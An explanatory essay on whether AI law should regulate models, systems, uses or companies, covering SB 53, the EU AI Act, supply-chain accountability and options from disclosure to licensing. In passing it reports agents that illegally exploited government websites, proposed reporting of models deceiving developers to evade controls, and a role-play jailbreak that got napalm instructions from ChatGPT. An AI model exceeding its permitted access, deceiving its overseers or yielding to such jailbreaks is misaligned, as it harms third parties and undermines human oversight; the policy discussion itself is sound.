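# Regulating AI Models or Regulating AI Uses

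## What an AI law can attach to: models, systems, uses and companies

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence must choose what their rules attach to. A legislature can impose duties on whoever trains a powerful AI model, on whoever uses AI for a sensitive purpose such as hiring or lending, or on any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. It can also split the duties among the companies between a trained model and the people it affects. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call the choice between models and uses a key debate in policy for the most advanced AI, but argue for regulating the company instead. This choice also determines who has to comply and how much that party can know about the harm in question.

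### From a trained model to a ranked list of applicants

In one ordinary commercial arrangement, a developer trains a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks. A software firm pays for access to the model and builds a recruitment tool on it. An employer then licenses the tool and uses it to rank job applicants. All three organisations have contributed to the ranking, but the applicant has probably dealt only with the employer.

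The developer's share is by far the most expensive. Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers. The developer first collects and filters text, images and other data. In pre-training, an algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, which specifies how to calculate with them. Further training makes the model more useful or suits it to a particular job. Fine-tuning is training of this kind on additional data, and companies other than the original developer can do it too.

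Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify the most capable models, and a California statute uses 10^26, ten times as many. It isn't always clear what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for instance, whether the total should include failed training runs that the developer had to restart, or the computing that produced artificial training data.

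The developer can keep the model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests through a programming interface, or it can publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model, and the developer may never learn who has done so.

A developer knows its data, its compute and the results of its own tests, but it may not know that someone is using its model to rank job applicants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that the builders of a base model need not know how others will fine-tune it, or why. There is also little public information about how models are used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, cites an index that scores developers on what they disclose. Developers scored lowest on disclosing the downstream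 impact of their models, with an average of 15%.

The software firm turns the model into an AI system, a working product. ChatGPT is a system, while GPT-5 is one of the models that has powered it. For the recruitment tool, the firm writes a system prompt, a standing instruction sent with each request, which might tell the model how to weigh experience against qualifications. It connects a database of past vacancies, adds filters and designs the screen that recruiters see. It may also fine-tune the model on old applications. The firm knows what the product is for but has limited access to the underlying model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines what happens when such a firm has to explain each prediction. Because the firm cannot probe the model as it would its own, it has to combine explanations from companies further up the chain, and the results become less reliable along the way. A rejected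 applicant who asks for reasons would run into this problem.

The employer, which lawyers call the deployer, controls how the system is used. It chooses the vacancies, sets the cut-off and decides whether a human recruiter reads the applications near the bottom. Only the employer can compare the rankings with the people it went on to hire, but it knows the least about where the rankings come from. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in such a chain can add prompts that change the model's behaviour, but each sees only its own. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains the "accountability horizon", a term Cobbe and colleagues used in 2023, as companies' limited view of the chain beyond their contractual partners.

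Suppose the tool marks down applicants who took time off to raise children. The cause may lie in the training data, the system prompt or the employer's cut-off, and none of the three organisations can find out alone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects for this reason to laws that place all responsibility on the user, who has to manage risks that other companies built in and that the user may not know about. It proposes keeping the user primarily responsible but giving other companies duties in proportion to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Some of the ignorance comes more from habit and contracts than from technology, since the software firm faces no technical barrier to showing the employer its prompt. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that companies in these chains often document or disclose little about what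 they depend on.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Even a distinction that seems clear, like the one between GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system, becomes contentious when one company has duties for the model and another has duties for the system. Someone then has to decide whether each component belongs to the model or the system.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to see how they distinguished models from systems. They found 83 definitions of a system or a related term but only 43 of a model. Many of the official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the outside world that an AI system uses before it acts. By 2024 it was describing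 the model as the component that makes inferences, while keeping the older sense in the same document. This inconsistency does little harm in a voluntary framework but is more awkward in a statute. California's SB 53 of 2025, for example, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", in words close to the OECD's definition of a system.

For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose defining a model narrowly, as the trained parameters and their architecture. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these with any other parts. A component belongs to the model if it is a lasting part of the system and consists of trained parameters.

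In the recruitment tool, the system prompt and the database of past vacancies are not part of the model because neither contains trained parameters. If the software firm fine-tunes the model by attaching an adapter, a small set of additional trained parameters, and leaves the original parameters unchanged, the adapter counts as part of the model. A filter that blocks abusive language is clearly a system component if it is a fixed list of forbidden words, but it may qualify as a model if it is a trained classifier.

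This test sorts components well but is a poor guide to how much a change matters. It treats a rewritten system prompt as leaving the model unchanged, even if every ranking comes out differently, but counts adding a tiny adapter as a change to the model. Sun and colleagues do not claim to settle when an altered model becomes a new one, and they note that fine-tuning with very little compute can change behaviour a great deal. Developers blur the line further by selling models and the systems around them together. OpenAI documented GPT-3 in a "model card" and switched to "system cards" with GPT-4. Google still calls its document for Gemini 3 Pro a model card, although it covers safety filters that belong to the product.

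Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the distinction. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. They had built the app on another company's model, and they argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in that model. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompt, configured the safety settings and designed the interaction. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, the service, partly over personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. Because OpenAI made both, the order reached a company that could answer for the training. If a separate firm had run the service, the order would have applied to a company with no control over the training data.

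Sun and colleagues treat the boundary as a way to ensure that some identifiable party bears each duty. As long as one does, they think companies may set the boundary themselves by contract.

### Four questions behind one label

Commentators often describe a law as "model-based" or "use-based" as though the label settled what kind of law it is. The label settles only the first of four questions:

1. What triggers the law? This is the fact that brings someone under it, such as an amount of training compute, a type of use or a level of company spending.
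2. Who bears the duty?
3. What does the duty require?
4. When does it apply: during training, at release, or in use?

Laws with the same trigger can place obligations on different companies at different moments. Consider a law triggered by the use of AI to rank job applicants. It could require the employer to tell applicants about the tool, the software firm to test the rankings for bias before selling the product, or even the developer to supply documentation to the software firm. Ball and Ramakrishnan also separate a law's trigger from its requirements. They want a company's spending to decide whether the law covers it, but they accept that some of the requirements might still concern the properties of particular models.

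Timing is the most constrained choice, because nobody can comply with a rule before knowing that it applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares four families of trigger and calls the moment when a triggering quantity can be measured its "determination time". A developer knows its own headcount at any time. It can estimate training compute before training starts, if only to draw up a budget. It can learn how well a model finds software vulnerabilities only once the model exists, and how many businesses depend on the model only after release. A law triggered by the number of users therefore cannot sensibly regulate how the developer handles training data, since training is over by the time the law applies. The report classifies training compute as a cost, while Ball and Ramakrishnan treat it as a property of the model. Laws that rely on it are usually called model-based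 rules.

SB 53 shows that a law can use a model to trigger duties that cover the company's wider conduct. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's online copy of the statute, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. As an employer, such a developer may not adopt any policy or contract that stops staff who work on safety risks from reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, even if the danger doesn't come from the model that crossed the threshold. Heavier duties depend on the company's revenue as well as the model's training compute. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers its internal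 governance and its in-house use of its models. The software firm and the employer in the recruitment example have no duties under these provisions because neither has trained a model on that scale.

### How the dispute arose

Before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the question of whether to regulate models or uses rarely came up. Regulators were mostly concerned with what Wang and colleagues call predictive AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants or screening tenants, and trained on past cases with known outcomes. A rule about hiring tools was in effect a rule about the models inside them, since those models only scored applicants. Testing was also comparatively simple, because an evaluator could hold back some of the past cases and check the system's predictions against the known outcomes. Early proposals, such as the European Commission's first draft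 of the AI Act in 2021, therefore listed risky uses and set out safeguards for each.

General-purpose models did not fit such lists. The same model can rank applicants, draft a contract or write a children's story, and Wang and colleagues find no regulatory objective that connects these activities. The applications share only technical properties, such as the model's size and the compute used to train it. These properties are easy to measure, but Wang and colleagues consider them poor proxies for harm and argue that rules based on them turn out "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

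Some legislators nonetheless saw a reason to regulate the model itself, because a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon is dangerous before any business has chosen a use for it. President Biden's 2023 executive order and the final text of the EU's AI Act both adopted compute thresholds. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models, but the governor vetoed it. The disagreement had widened by the summer of 2025. Wang and colleagues advised lawmakers in June to target use cases and their effects, and Ball and Ramakrishnan advised them in July to regulate the large developers.

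## The case for regulating uses

The case for regulating how people use AI, while leaving its development alone, rests on four claims:

1. Harm depends on the context in which someone uses a model, and the model cannot see that context.
2. The maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee or prevent every misuse of it.
3. Fraud, discrimination and abuse are illegal whatever tool the offender uses.
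4. Duties on development weigh most heavily on small firms.

If the claims about context and foresight are right, duties on developers will prevent little harm. If the law already forbids the harm, such duties are also unnecessary, and they burden small firms. It does not strictly follow that the law should regulate uses instead of models, because a duty that prevents only some harm may still be worth imposing. The strength of the case therefore depends largely on the extent to which each claim is true.

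### Harm depends on context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, ask what it would take to stop a language model from writing phishing emails, which trick people into clicking on a dangerous link or attachment. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to follow a link, but a marketing email could use the same words. The fraud is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could rule out phishing only by making the model refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to "trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

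Misuse can succeed even when a model's safety training works as intended and no one tricks the model into ignoring it. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing later. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about synthetic biology in general. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where attacks happen. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work equally well on emails that humans write.

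*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a direct reply, argues against any blanket rule about where safety measures belong, because some make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting. The objection is strongest for capabilities with few harmless uses. Narayanan and Kapoor accept it for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

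They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nudes, because that hinders ordinary users far less than blocking all emails would. By this reasoning, a refusal can be justified even when the model lacks context, provided it turns away few enough legitimate requests. That may be the case for some kinds of weapons research.

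Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that harmful and harmless requests overlap heavily in just the areas that worry people most. Growing cells in a laboratory is a routine skill, and network defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. That answer is convincing for hacking, but less so for the few steps in making a pathogen more dangerous that hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to take.

Their argument is also narrower than the title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to bias or accidents. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, because a user's purpose is easier to judge from an account's hundreds of queries than from any single one. Developers would still have this duty when customers use a model through the developer's own servers.

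### The maker of a general tool cannot prevent every misuse

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, opposed California's SB 1047 in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard writes that a model's creator "can not ensure that a model is never used to do something harmful", and that the same is true of the makers of web browsers, calculators and word processors. Howard argues that if the law made these creators liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to create such tools.

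Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares AI models to electric motors. A motor becomes an application only when it is built into something such as a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* explains Ng's view that the law should regulate the blender and the bomb, because making motor manufacturers liable for everything that contains a motor would limit what people could build with motors.

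Even if developers cannot prevent every misuse, it does not follow that they should have no duty to prevent any. The law can hold a motor manufacturer responsible for a motor that catches fire in normal use without holding it responsible for a bomb that contains one. The comparison also fails after the sale, because a manufacturer can no longer monitor its motors, whereas a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious accounts and close them.

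Supporters of the claim reply that a duty of reasonable care is less modest than it sounds. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter that DeepLearning.AI published, describes a hypothetical developer who takes what seem to be reasonable precautions today. A few years later, after opinion has shifted, a prosecutor persuades a jury that they were not reasonable. The developer could not have known what the jury would decide. This is a serious objection to vague duties, but it does not apply to specific ones. According to a California Assembly analysis, the later SB 53 sets no particular standards for a developer's disclosures and only requires the developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risks. A jury can therefore find that a company failed to publish this explanation without deciding whether its precautions were reasonable.

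The motor comparison fits open-weight models better, since the developer cannot monitor or withdraw them after release. Howard has another reason for wanting such releases. His earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), warns that restrictions would leave the full versions of powerful models with very few people, who would have far more power than those limited to a restricted service. This is an argument against limiting access, and it has little bearing on a duty to test a model or publish the results.

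In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard proposes legislating for systems instead of models. This is not quite the same as regulating uses, because a rule on systems would still cover OpenAI as the maker of ChatGPT, whatever ChatGPT's customers did with it.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026) make a more recent version of the claim in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. They argue that because current AI cannot offer hard guarantees of good behaviour, governments should put guardrails on its use and consequences. They cite Anthropic's report in October 2026 that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. The case suggests that even a developer cannot guarantee how its product will behave. But if no user asked the agents to break the law, there is no user to punish under a rule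 about misuse, and the developer is an obvious candidate for responsibility. Dhar and Sedoc also want companies to monitor their own systems.

### Existing law already forbids the harm

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) writes that "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups and so has a stake in how AI is regulated. Someone who uses AI to commit fraud, violate a person's civil rights or share intimate images without consent is as liable as if they had used another tool. Perault compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but does not dictate how manufacturers make hammers. Perault claims that governments have long regulated technology this way.

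*A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime*, from a16z, makes the same case about incentives: "Regulating development is a bank shot; regulating harm aims straight at the target." A bank shot reaches its target by bouncing off something else. The guide considers prosecuting fraudsters more likely to reduce fraud than asking everyone who builds a tool that might be useful for fraud to assess that possibility in advance.

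Existing law may well be enough to deal with fraud, provided that the authorities can find the fraudster and prove the case. Perault concedes that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need to coordinate and share information. Discrimination law may cover an employer's ranking tool, but it does little to help a rejected job applicant who never learns that a model produced the ranking. Ball and Ramakrishnan grant that many harmful uses are already illegal, but they worry that rules on uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development.

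Perault responds to the practical difficulties by proposing more money for enforcement instead of laws on development. Relying on existing powers has precedent, since Wang and colleagues note that regulators had long applied sector-specific rules to predictive AI. More money would help with a shortage of investigators, but it would not by itself give the applicant information about the model. A law requiring employers to disclose their ranking tools could provide that information without regulating the developer, but it would be a new law. Perault is open to new laws if they address risks for which there is evidence and their benefits outweigh their costs.

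### Duties on development fall hardest on small firms

Perault argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while startups already struggle to pay for computing power and skilled staff. Audits and impact assessments would therefore give the largest developers another advantage, and consumers would have fewer products to choose from.

Legislators can easily address this by exempting small firms. The vetoed SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, a limit that a California Assembly analysis stressed in calling the bill's requirements "not onerous". In 2025 a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to spare smaller startups, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law set the threshold at $500 million.

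In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, the investor Guido Appenzeller calls thresholds of this kind "a time bomb". Perault, in the same conversation, rejects thresholds based on training cost or compute and would look at a company's market presence instead. The worry is reasonable for a fixed amount of compute, which may be exceptional today and ordinary in a few years. It doesn't seem to apply to SB 53's revenue threshold, since a company with half a billion dollars in annual revenue is no longer small. Perault's alternative is also a threshold, so in proposing it he concedes that a law on developers can spare small firms. But it would take effect too late to govern training, as would a threshold based on the number of users.

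A law can hurt small firms even when it exempts them, because many of them build on other companies' models. In a16z's January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the firm's staff argue that uncertainty about regulation already discourages open-source releases. An exemption for small developers doesn't help a startup if the model it wants to build on is never released. This argument is better than the one about lawyers, but it depends on how many releases such laws prevent.

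Rules on uses affect small firms differently from rules on models, because few companies train frontier models and a great many use them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes at length, warns that regulating uses means checking what everyone does with AI and making them all file paperwork. If the rule applied to the technology instead, he argues, the laboratory could handle it alone and everyone else would be free. The newsletter calls this "a serious misunderstanding" because it conflates different ways of regulating.

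The reply is right about laws against fraud, which require no paperwork from a small business that never commits any, but it does not help with a rule that makes every employer test its hiring software. According to a16z, one merit of regulating uses is that it holds companies accountable regardless of size. A ten-person company that only deploys AI could therefore have more duties under this approach than under a law on frontier developers.

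### Three versions of the view

People who agree that the law should focus on uses can still disagree about whether it needs to change.

**Enforcing existing law** requires money and trained staff more than new statutes. Perault's position is close to this approach, and Chisholm took a similar position in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, published by the Foundation for Economic Education in October 2026. a16z treats the approach as provisional. In the January 2026 podcast, its staff say policymakers should concentrate on harmful uses until they better understand AI's marginal risks.

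A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in one part of cybersecurity, the automated detection of software flaws. By May 2026 they wrote, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that AI might again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. Anyone who argues for regulating uses because marginal risk is low has to keep checking whether it is still low.

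Howard wants to add rules for listed high-risk uses. In a passage that Willison reproduced, he calls for regulating AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Deployers in those areas would have duties before anything went wrong, which supporters of the enforcement-only position want to avoid. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that starting with such uses is practical because governments can and already do regulate domestic uses such as lending and medical diagnosis, whereas frontier development is global and no single country controls it.

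People can support such rules without opposing duties on developers. Howell (2026) says in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI is "as important" as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not be expected to do it alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan want society to build resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The aim is to make attacks fail or do less damage, regardless of who made the model or what tool the attacker used. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want a broad set of defences in which alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, is only one part. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities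 to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want safety to depend on keeping those models from people who would misuse them.

In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access is brittle. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because a weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no equivalent because its core techniques are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared.

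Kapoor and Narayanan model resilience on the response to computer worms. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and distributed corrections more reliably, rather than restricting access to the internet. Automated tools have for years found vulnerabilities at a scale no human could match. These tools were free to everyone, but defenders had an advantage because they had deeper access to their own systems. In biology, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology materials, tracking of dangerous substances, and tests in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) extends the idea to organisations that run critical infrastructure in the United States, where it finds that the adoption of AI is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

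*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes the broader outlook behind this approach, including the expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. Responding to a similar challenge, Kapoor and Narayanan say that slow adoption supports their forecasts about jobs, while their view of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They add that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change its practices.

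A hospital does have to wait, however, which is a difficulty for them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan hold that human and organisational change is the slow part of any transition. If they are right, attackers will often be ready before defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the transition will not be smooth by default, and their version of the view leaves room for some duties on developers. They see some value in having developers submit models for evaluation before release, because this could give defenders time to prepare. They also count transparency and auditing requirements as common ground with people who favour stronger intervention.

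This approach also requires a capable government. Legislators must fund it, agencies must work together, and somebody has to pass warnings quickly to small organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well, and suspect that this makes restrictions on a few companies look attractive. It is also unclear who should pay. In 2024 they wrote that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that developers, who profit from AI's beneficial uses, morally ought to bear some of it. In 2026 they note that resilience, unlike restrictions on release, imposes no costs on AI companies. Unless a legislature finds a way to charge developers, taxpayers and the schools and hospitals that need protecting will pay most of the bill.

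## The case for duties on developers of frontier models

A legislature could make developers remove more of the danger before they release a model, rather than leave schools and hospitals to pay for their own protection. The argument for this starts with the developer's place in the supply chain, because every product built on a model inherits its capabilities and flaws. The developer also knows the model better than anyone else and can change it most cheaply. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the more danger they remove, the less their customers have to deal with.

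### One repair against 10,000 audits

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general-purpose model ranks job applicants lower when their CVs mention a career break, and that 10,000 employers use recruitment tools built on it. A rule on uses requires each employer to spend $20,000 auditing its tool, for a total of $200 million. If each audit has an 80% chance of finding the flaw, about 2,000 employers will miss it. A rule on developers requires one company to spend $5 million testing and retraining the model, and the correction reaches all 10,000 tools. Even if every employer then spends $3,000 checking its own settings, the total is $35 million.

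The saving disappears if the flaw is outside the model, for example in the employers' own cut-offs, because the developer's $5 million then achieves nothing. The saving also depends on the developer thinking to test for career breaks.

The example also leaves out the software firms. If 50 of them supplied all 10,000 employers and each spent $200,000 on an audit, the audits would cost $10 million, not much more than the developer's repair. But the audits would only find the flaw, not remove it. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that developers can adjust the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests, while the companies that buy access to it can do neither. A software firm could delete career dates from CVs before the model processes them, but it would need a new workaround for every new flaw.

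During negotiations on the EU's AI Act, the Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the builders of general-purpose systems should bear most of the responsibility because they have the money and knowledge to comply. Ritchie and colleagues expect most of the economic gains from AI to come from its use, so they think a country loses less by burdening development than by burdening adoption. They also worry, more speculatively, that thousands of applications will depend on a handful of models and could then fail together. They compare this risk to the one posed by the largest banks, which governments regulate directly for similar reasons.

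### Severe risks to public safety

Much of the debate about frontier models goes back to Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They were concerned with models that might, for instance, help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They argued that rules for sensitive sectors would miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons:

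- **Capabilities can be unexpected.** In a later article, Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation: Safeguards Amid Rapid Progress*, recall that researchers had access to GPT-3 for nine months before anyone discovered how much better it did when told to think step by step. If a dangerous capability goes unnoticed in the same way, the person who finds it may not work in any regulated sector.
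- **Safeguards can fail.** In April 2023 a user obtained instructions for making napalm by asking ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother telling a bedtime story.
- **Models spread.** Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

Anderljung and colleagues accept much of the case for regulating uses. They agree that harm may depend on context the developer cannot see, and they would call a capability dangerous only if its marginal risk was significant. They differ from Perault mainly over timing. Perault would punish the offender, but prosecution does little good after a pandemic has begun. This argument justifies early intervention against severe harms that are hard to reverse, but it gives much less support to a duty to prevent phishing.

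The case for duties on developers also assumes that training a highly capable model will remain expensive. Anderljung and colleagues concede that if millions of people could afford to train one, governments might have to put more effort into regulating uses and defending against attacks. That possibility is one reason Kapoor and Narayanan call restrictions on access brittle.

Ritchie and colleagues apply the argument to the United Kingdom, where governments had preferred to regulate AI at the point of use through existing regulators. Their proposal keeps this approach and adds three duties for frontier developers: to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, to protect models from theft, and to give relevant information to regulators, users and the companies that build on the models. They point to medicines and aircraft in answer to Ng's view that the law should regulate applications.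 A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and doctors still have to prescribe it properly.

The comparison with drugs shows that a government can regulate both a product and its use. It is less helpful for deciding what a developer should have to prove, because a regulator can ask whether a drug is safe for a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no comparable single use to assess. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that nobody can count all the uses of a model like ChatGPT's. Harris favoured regulating the model for the most extreme risks and its applications for other risks.

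### Making large developers answer to their customers

A second group of advocates bases its case on ordinary harms and the contracts between companies. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act attached duties to high-risk uses, so the developer of a model built for no particular use largely avoided them. The Council, which represents the member states, later proposed some duties for these developers. But a developer could avoid those duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in the model's instructions, provided it had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

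In a 2023 policy brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues objected that a disclaimer of this kind would pass all liability to customers who lacked the access and resources to deal with the risks. A developer could prohibit use in recruitment in its terms, still profit from a recruitment tool built on its model, and leave the firm that built the tool liable for biased training data. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation whose staff helped lead the group, announced more than 50 further signatories.

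The brief cites models that produce hate speech or reproduce phone numbers and medical documents from their training data. It claims that such harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI [general-purpose AI] model itself". This is too strong, since a software firm could filter out many phone numbers before a user saw them. But every firm would have to build such a filter, and the personal data would still be in the model.

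Anderljung and colleagues want strict duties for the few models that might endanger public safety. The brief calls for covering any model versatile enough for high-risk uses, including fairly mundane statistical models that can be adapted to predict health risks or allocate welfare benefits. A law limited to frontier models would leave out most of these models and give no added protection to the small firms that build on them.

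### From disclosure to licensing

Legislators also have to decide how much to require of developers. The main options, from least to most demanding, are disclosure, reasonable care, outside audits and licensing. The more demanding options give outsiders more say over whether a developer may release a model.

**Disclosure** requires developers to report what they are doing but leaves the decisions to them. In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives circulated a draft bill covering developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would require these developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and deployment decisions, issue a safety report before deploying each new frontier model, and report accidents to a federal centre.

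The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced that July, defines the incidents that developers must report. A summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026) lists theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Only one of these requires harm to have occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) notes that developers would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal. Such reports can warn a regulator early, but the regulator needs further power to act on them.

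**Reasonable care** requires the developer to take the precautions a careful company would take. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want such a duty, together with a power to block unsafe models. In practice, the developer has to look for foreseeable dangers, act on what it finds and keep records that would persuade a court. The duty can adapt to new risks without a new statute, but a company may learn only afterwards that it did too little. Ritchie and colleagues propose an equally open-ended duty to avoid "intolerable risks", but they would have an expert regulator supervise it, which should give companies more warning than a jury's verdict.

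In an **outside audit**, someone other than the developer checks the developer's claims. Anderljung and colleagues say auditors need expertise, enough time and money, and access to the features that users will have. They warn that a shallow audit can give false assurance. The FRONTIER Act would license private organisations as auditors. ARI, an advocacy group, objects that this market would take years to set up and that the July version left developers to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The bill did, however, allow the Secretary of Commerce to issue emergency orders suspending or restricting models, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026). Congress may not be the first to act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety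 auditors.

**Licensing** requires the developer to get permission first. For the riskiest systems, Anderljung and Korinek suggest that the developer should present a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, which the regulator then probes. They put the burden of proof on the company because it has far more technical expertise than the regulator. Anderljung and colleagues describe how the findings might determine what happens next:

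| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely | No extra restrictions |
| Tests find no severe risk but leave notable uncertainty | Close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some uses are dangerous and others safe | Safeguards such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot reliably reduce | No release |

They would also consider licensing development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use new models internally first. In 2023, they thought licensing might be excessive for existing models.

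By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several versions of such duties. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a House draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The House draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

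### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could centralise power in the companies that obtain licences. They also warn that, because much of the expertise is in the companies, a regulator could come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. Anderljung and Korinek propose subsidies for smaller developers and antitrust action against abuses of market power.

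Exempting small firms from the heavier duties, as SB 53 does, protects startups but not a challenger about to grow large enough to lose the exemption. Publishing a safety framework is a modest expense for that company, but waiting months for a licence could ruin it, so the objection is much weaker against disclosure than against licensing.

### What a test of the model can show

A model may pass its tests and then become more capable when other companies add a search engine, a new prompting technique or further training. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and to be able to withdraw a model quickly, an approach that works only while the developer controls the model.

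The difficulty is greater for ordinary harms. The 2023 brief, which favours duties on developers, cautions that a facial recognition model can score well overall and still do much worse for racial minorities. It adds that general-purpose models have too many possible uses for any benchmark to cover. A developer can test for known biases, but only a test of a finished recruitment tool will show how it treats a particular employer's applicants.

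### Licensing and the US Constitution

In the United States, a licensing law might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to do so is a prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication), and courts are generally hostile to prior restraints.

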